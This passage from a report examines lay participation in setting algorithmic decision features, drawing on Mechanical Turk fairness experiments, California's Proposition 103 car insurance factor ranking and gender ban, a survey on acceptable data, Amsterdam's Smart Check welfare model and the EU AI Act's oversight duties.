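All the workers believed that another Mechanical Turk recruit had chosen the algorithm. The experiment therefore shows how people react to different features when someone like them has made the choice, but not whether they would have reacted worse if a company had made it. It also gives a panel reason for caution, because the selectors had nothing at stake and saw no problem with using parents' income, but some of the people it had supposedly helped to reject held its use against the selectors.

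### The pull of a favourable outcome

People's ratings of a procedure depend heavily on whether it has just favoured them. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told 579 Mechanical Turk workers about an algorithm that supposedly awarded a "Master" qualification, which gives workers access to better-paid tasks. The descriptions varied in who had built the algorithm, how it worked, how much the organisation published about it and whether staff reviewed its decisions. Participants also saw error rates, which were either similar across groups or very unequal, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Each participant was then told that they had passed or failed, with the result assigned at random.

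People who failed rated the algorithm's fairness 1.04 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who passed. Unequal error rates lowered the rating by only 0.40 points. Failing lowered ratings even among people who had expected to fail, so disappointment cannot fully explain the effect.

When the researchers added the pass or fail result to a regression that already included the error rates and the person's own expectation, it explained another 12% of the variation in ratings. The error rates explained less than 2% when added last, and all the facts about how the organisation had built and used the algorithm together explained less than 1%.

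None of the descriptions gave workers a say, so this does not show that having a say has no effect. Unequal errors lowered ratings by about one point more when an outside company had built the algorithm than when the organisation's own staff had. People may ask who is responsible for a model mainly when they see something wrong with it.

AIhub's *benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) reports a study in which more than 1,000 people considered scenarios about online dating and shares. They were quite open to leaving the decision to an algorithm if they expected it to get them what they wanted.

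The effect of a favourable result can easily be mistaken for the effect of having a say. Suppose a bank asks its customers to vote on features, and the new model approves more loans. Average satisfaction will probably rise even if nobody cares about the vote, because more customers get loans. To isolate the effect of the vote, the bank would have to compare rejected applicants who had a say with rejected applicants who did not. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

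### What people did and what they said

The studies also differ in whether they observed behaviour or asked for opinions:

| Study | Participants' say over features | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey | None | Behaviour: use of the algorithm in paid forecasting |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | Choice of inputs, in some conditions | Behaviour: reliance on the model |
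| Gubaydullina and colleagues | Weight of one input, in one group | Behaviour: choice of the computer for paid forecasts |
| Lee and colleagues | Features drawn from interviews, weights set by participants | Opinions: trust and fairness |
| Estornell and colleagues | Selectors chose between sets; workers had none | Both: ratings and sharing of a bonus |
| Wang, Harper and Zhu | None | Opinions: fairness |

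Only two of these studies measured whether having a say over a model's inputs made people more willing to use it, and neither found a reliable effect. The favourable evidence from Pittsburgh is what participants said in interviews. Most surveys of algorithmic fairness, including the one by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, collect ratings from people who had no say.

None of the six studies measured compliance, such as whether defendants turn up for hearings or rejected applicants accept the decision. The expectation that people will comply more with models that seem fairer comes from research on human authorities, mainly courts and police. The closest substitute is the bonus in Estornell and colleagues' study, but the stakes in sharing part of a dollar are much lower than in accepting a night in jail.

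A bank that had let its customers choose the features could test this directly by mentioning their role in a random half of its refusal letters and comparing how many people in each half appealed. Fewer appeals would not be entirely good, because some refusals are mistakes and an applicant who trusts the process may be less likely to challenge one.

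## Feature rules made by voters and citizen panels

Outside research, laypeople rarely choose a model's features, and officials who involve them usually want only advice. In Amsterdam, for example, a council representing welfare recipients could comment on a model for screening benefit applications but could not stop the city from testing it. California's voters had more power in 1988, when they passed Proposition 103, a law that ranks the facts car insurers may use to set prices.

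### A ranking set by voters

Car insurers forecast how much a driver's claims will cost and charge riskier drivers more. Before 1988, California let them use any reasonable fact that the law did not prohibit, and good drivers in Los Angeles often paid more than bad drivers elsewhere. The author of Proposition 103, Harvey Rosenfield, promised voters that insurers would have to look at people's driving records before their addresses. As the California Court of Appeal explained in *Spanish Speaking Citizens' Foundation, Inc. v. Low* (2000), the law makes these factors determine premiums, in decreasing order of importance:

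1. the driver's safety record
2. the number of miles driven each year
3. years of driving experience
4. other factors that the state's insurance commissioner approves and that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss.

The law replaced a list of banned features with a list of permitted ones, and an insurer that uses any other feature is guilty of unfair discrimination. The law also limits how much each feature may matter, which a yes-or-no vote on each feature can't do.

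Californians had to accept or reject a whole package, so the vote doesn't show how many wanted this ranking. According to Jaffee and Russell (1998), in *The Causes and Consequences of Rate Regulation in the Auto Insurance Industry*, the measure also cut premiums by 20% and required insurers to accept any good driver who applied. It passed narrowly, with more support in counties where premiums were higher. Jaffee and Russell consider this pattern consistent with both self-interest and a belief that the differences in premiums between counties were unfair.

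### What "importance" came to mean

To apply the ranking, regulators had to decide how to measure a factor's importance. Lyn Hunstad notes in the California Department of Insurance's *Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors* that the proposition did not provide a method and that none was generally accepted. The state chose a factor's average effect on premiums, whether up or down, and calls this the factor's weight.

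Suppose an insurer has four customers and a base price of $800. It multiplies the price by 1.5 for a driver in a costly district and by 0.5 for one in a cheap district, and leaves the other two unchanged, so the premiums are $1,200, $400, $800 and $800. Location changes two premiums by $400 and two by nothing, so its weight, the average change, is $200. If that is too high for location's place in the ranking, the insurer can "temper" the factor by moving its multipliers closer to 1. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the first two premiums become $960 and $640, and the weight falls to $80.

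The insurer still collects $3,200. But if the original premiums matched the expected cost of claims, the driver in the lower-cost district now pays $240 too much and the driver in the higher-cost district pays $240 too little, which is called a cross-subsidy. Insurers can also "pump" a factor that carries too little weight by moving its multipliers further from 1.

The first commissioner to write rules, in 1989 and 1990, required tempering, but a judge blocked the rules as actuarially unsound and unfair to the drivers who would pay the subsidy. Rules adopted in 1996 were much weaker. They required only the *average* weight of the optional factors to be below the weight of each mandatory one. The plan of State Farm, the state's largest car insurer, complied with these weights for liability cover:

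| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety record (mandatory) | 20.65 |
| Annual mileage (mandatory) | 13.64 |
| Driving experience (mandatory) | 10.51 |
| Location | 34.60 |
| Gender and marital status | 25.10 |
| Years with the company | 15.51 |
| One car or several | 14.52 |
| Six minor factors together | 8.44 |
| Average of the ten optional factors | 9.82 |

Location mattered more than the driver's safety record, although the campaign had promised the opposite. The four heaviest optional factors had an average weight of 22.4, which would have broken the rule, but the plan complied because six factors that hardly affected anyone's premium brought the average down. Several cities and consumer groups sued, but in 2000 the California Court of Appeal upheld the rules, finding the law ambiguous enough to allow them.

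Voters had set the order of the factors, but for years officials and judges determined whether it had much effect. In 2006 the commissioner proposed new rules to make ZIP codes count for less. A spokesman quoted in Insurance Journal's *Garamendi's proposed auto rate regs will likely cause rate hikes* (2006) said that bad drivers in good ZIP codes were getting a break while good drivers in ZIP codes that insurers disliked were paying too much. California's regulations now require every optional factor to weigh less than each mandatory one.

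### Accuracy and who pays more

The ranking probably makes premiums predict claims less accurately. The first commissioner concluded that if insurers priced purely by cost, the optional factors would very likely account for more of the risk than any one of the three mandatory factors, and possibly more than all three combined. A committee with members from insurers, consumer groups and the department agreed that tempering would probably raise premiums outside cities and lower them in some inner-city areas.

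Location predicts claims. In the five years before the vote, drivers in Los Angeles County faced injury claims at 2.4 times the state average rate. PropertyCasualty360's *Study Backs Territorial Rates For Auto Insurance* (2004) reports similar findings on large cities from the Insurance Research Council, which insurers support. Yet Jaffee and Russell calculate that 95% of insured cars in Los Angeles County had no such claim in those five years. A driver with a clean record could therefore see the high premium as a charge for other people's accidents.

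Insurers also didn't measure the risk of each place very precisely. A 2005 paper listed in the California Department of Insurance's *Auto Studies* compared neighbouring ZIP codes. Claim costs differed by more than 30% in only 4% of the pairs, but in 22% at least one company's location factors differed by that much. Giving location less weight removes some of these errors along with useful information. None of this research tested forecasts with and without the ranking on held-out claims, so it can't show how much accuracy California gave up.

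The effect on premiums is better documented, though mostly through simulations. Opponents warned in 1988 that two-thirds of drivers would pay 22% more on average. In 1994 the department tested two ways of applying the ranking, using more than 10 million records from the 11 largest insurers. For at least 90% of drivers, the premium changed by less than 10% or moved in the direction the law intended, which was down for safe, experienced or low-mileage drivers and up for others. In a related simulation, Hunstad estimated that about 4% of drivers would pay at least $100 more for six months of injury cover, about 4% at least $100 less, and most would stay within $30 of their old premium.

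The 1994 study may understate the effect of a strict ranking. It treated location as two factors, one for how often people in an area filed claims and one for how much those claims cost. Each had to weigh less than the mandatory factors, but together they could weigh more. The department acknowledged that splitting location reduced the changes in premiums.

Interested groups disputed the results. In Insurance Journal's *PIFC Says Auto Rates will Skyrocket for Drivers in 51 Calif. Counties* (2003), an insurers' trade group predicted rate increases in 51 of the state's 58 counties, but its prediction assumed a more drastic change, the complete removal of location. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, replied that the department's own research showed that increases would fall mainly on drivers with worse records, less experience or higher mileage. Both could be right, because average premiums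 in a county can rise while its safest drivers pay less. According to the court, the 51 counties included four of the state's ten largest urban centres.

Hunter, Feltner and Heller (2013), in a report for the Consumer Federation of America, another campaign group, credit Proposition 103 with saving drivers more than $100 billion. Even if that estimate is right, the saving can't be credited to the ranking, because the same law introduced the price cut and official approval of premiums, and the ranking mainly determines how drivers share the total cost. California had no control group that got the ranking without the other reforms. A simulation can separate the ranking's effect from theirs, but only by assuming that drivers keep buying the same insurance.

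That assumption is doubtful. Across California's counties, Jaffee and Russell found that 10% higher premiums were associated with about 6% fewer insured cars per household. Drivers who pay the subsidy may therefore insure fewer cars, while some uninsured drivers may buy cover because their premiums fall. Jaffee and Russell consider the overall effect on people's welfare unclear.

### Removing gender

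California's later ban on gender as a factor in car insurance rates came from the insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, not the voters. It took effect on 1 January 2019 (California Department of Insurance, *Commissioner issues regulations prohibiting gender discrimination in automobile insurance rates*, 2019). Jones wanted premiums to depend on things drivers could control. The department's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2018) adds that gender no longer seemed to have a substantial link with risk, since some companies found women riskier and others found men riskier. Insurers also had no data for pricing the newly recognised nonbinary category.

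The department cited an actuarial principle that a system for classifying risks should be acceptable to the public. It used laws and court decisions that recognised nonbinary people, rather than a survey, as evidence of the public's values.

Insurers had to delete the effect of gender from their models instead of refitting the models without it. They had to keep the multipliers of factors they had not combined with gender, and adjust the base price so that total revenue stayed the same. Most other factors therefore could not gain weight as proxies for gender in the first revised plan, just as other weights stay the same when someone sets one to zero by hand.

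Each insurer also had to calculate how the rule would change premiums for the vehicles it already insured. This isolates the rule's immediate effect better than comparing premiums across years, but it can't show whether drivers later switched insurers or considered the new prices fairer.

Young women were the best-known losers. KQED's *What California's 'Nonbinary' Gender Designation Will Cost Teen Drivers* reports that insurers could no longer charge teenage women less than teenage men. An insurance industry representative quoted in Pew's *What Women Pay More Than Men for Auto Insurance* (2019) predicted that rates for drivers in general would change by only about $25 a year in either direction. She rejected a Consumer Federation of America finding that women nationwide often paid more than men, but had no figures to counter it.

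A 1993 simulation also suggests that removing such features mainly affects the young. When Hunstad replaced age, marital status and gender in one pricing plan with a factor based on years licensed, 74% of all drivers stayed within 5% of their old premium. Young married drivers paid an average of 11% more, and young single drivers paid 3% to 9% less.

Insurers still had other ways to distinguish between drivers. In May 2019 a new commissioner called a hearing on premiums that depended on drivers' occupation or education (California Department of Insurance, *Notice of Investigatory Hearing on the Use of Group Rating*, 2019). Neither was among the 16 optional factors in the 2000 ruling. A list of permitted features evidently needs continuing enforcement, because insurers can define new groups.

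### What Americans accept and what the law allows

California's rules match public opinion in some respects. Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate*, asked a representative sample of 1,095 American adults to rate 16 kinds of information that a car insurer might use and 16 that a lender might use. Respondents were told that the company's statistical analysis had shown each kind to be predictive. About three-quarters considered it fair for an insurer to use accident history, and about the same share considered it fair to use speeding tickets. Both are part of the safety record, which California's rules put first.

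Opinions of a feature depended heavily on the decision it was used for. Speeding tickets were more accepted for car insurance than for loans, where only 33% thought it fair to use them. In contrast, 68% accepted credit scores for loans but 36% did for car insurance. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether lenders should consider how many addresses an applicant had had in five years, with 36% calling it fair and 37% unfair.

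The law often draws the line elsewhere:

| Fact | Public opinion | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Race, in lending | About three-quarters called it unfair | Banned |
| Sex, in car insurance | Among the least accepted facts | Many states allowed it, but California and six others did not in 2019 |
| Credit score, in car insurance | 36% called it fair | A major factor in many insurers' prices, but banned in California |
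| Grocery purchases, in car insurance | About three-quarters called it unfair | Not on California's list; American law elsewhere generally bans only a few kinds of information |

The count of states comes from Insurance Journal's *California Prohibits Auto Insurers From Considering Gender When Setting Prices* (2019). A legislature that bans particular features has to anticipate each new one, such as grocery purchases, whereas an insurer in California must get approval before using one.

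People did not reliably find a fact acceptable because it reflected a person's choices, contrary to Jones's reasoning about control. They rated browsing history, social media activity and grocery purchases among the least acceptable facts, alongside race and sex. People who called a fact fair mostly saw a logical connection with claims or repayment. Those who called it unfair often objected that it lumped together people who deserved different treatment, such as a night-shift worker and a drug dealer who both drive late at night. The commissioner's spokesman had made much the same complaint about ZIP codes in 2006.

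Kiviat's survey recorded people's opinions but did not test the effects of acting on them. Respondents did not learn who would pay more if a company stopped using a particular fact, so someone who objects to the use of credit scores might still prefer it to paying a higher premium.

### Advice without a veto

In Amsterdam, the laypeople had a direct interest in the model but no power over it. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would do this first screening. Its developers hoped it would lead to fewer investigations and that a higher share of them would find real errors.

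Amsterdam's final model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of recorded addresses. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city left out gender, nationality and age because it thought they would lead to bias. The city also tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes.

Officials presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others representing recipients' interests. After three meetings, the council's feedback had led the city to cut the number of features and exclude some that could introduce bias, including age. But in March 2022 members wrote that the whole project affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. They considered it disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

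The city went ahead with the model. The Participation Council could recommend which features to remove, but it could not reject the model, choose the measure of fairness or set the cutoff. Even the elected city council only received notice of the live trial, in the month it was due to start. Letting people choose features gives them little control if their main objection is to having a model at all.

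### Bias that changed direction

The city judged fairness by each group's false positive share, which, unlike the false positive rate, divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives both for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
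| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The figures also imply that 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants had applications that needed no investigation. Even if the city had wrongly flagged the same share of each group, 13.7%, the false positive rate would have been 34% among non-Dutch applicants and 26% among Dutch applicants. By the last measure in the table, the model was less fair to Dutch applicants.

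Applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as those with Western ones to be wrongly flagged, although the model had no access to nationality. The city then used nationality to reweight the training data, without adding it as a feature. Applications that had deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant was non-Western and more if the applicant was Western. The reverse applied to applications that had not deserved investigation.

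| Stage | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Non-Dutch nationals by 30%, non-Western nationals by almost 100%, men by 14% |
| Reweighted model, on the same test applications | Almost no gap by Western or non-Western nationality, but men still at a disadvantage |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Women by 22%, and Dutch nationals |

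Reweighting also increased the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and others. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned the city that correcting for migration background would not guarantee fairness to other groups, such as migrant women.

The pilot, in summer 2023, covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The cutoff was part of the problem because it was suited to the training data, in which more than half the cases had deserved investigation. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so this cutoff flagged too many. A higher cutoff could have fixed that, but the cutoff does not explain why the bias changed direction. With so few applications, chance may have contributed to that change.

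In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project after the model failed its tests. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop about 20 months earlier. The development team wanted about 12 more months, but Groot Wassink said it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. Screening of applicants returned to caseworkers, whose errors the city already knew were unequal.

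Excluding nationality did not prevent unequal errors by nationality in this case. The published results compare versions of the model before and after reweighting, not before and after the Participation Council's changes, so they can't show whether the council's advice made the model fairer. The pilot also had no clear control group. Pulitzer Center describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible.

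### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law requires human oversight of such models but gives the people affected no vote on their features. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness, or risks and prices in life and health insurance. Car insurance is not on that list. Under Article 14, designers must make it possible for the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

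Public bodies and some private users must also assess the system's likely effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups in this assessment where appropriate, but the binding articles do not require it. The articles do impose the weaker duty of informing people. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and organisations must tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

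None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in 2026, partly because technical standards were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as those used in benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products. The original date for benefit decisions was 2 August 2026.

Oversight may not be enough to gain the trust of the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI decisions only slightly. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in the design. Amsterdam had done that. It had also assessed the model's impact on human rights, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of algorithms. Even if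 the Act had applied at the time, the city could have overruled the Participation Council.
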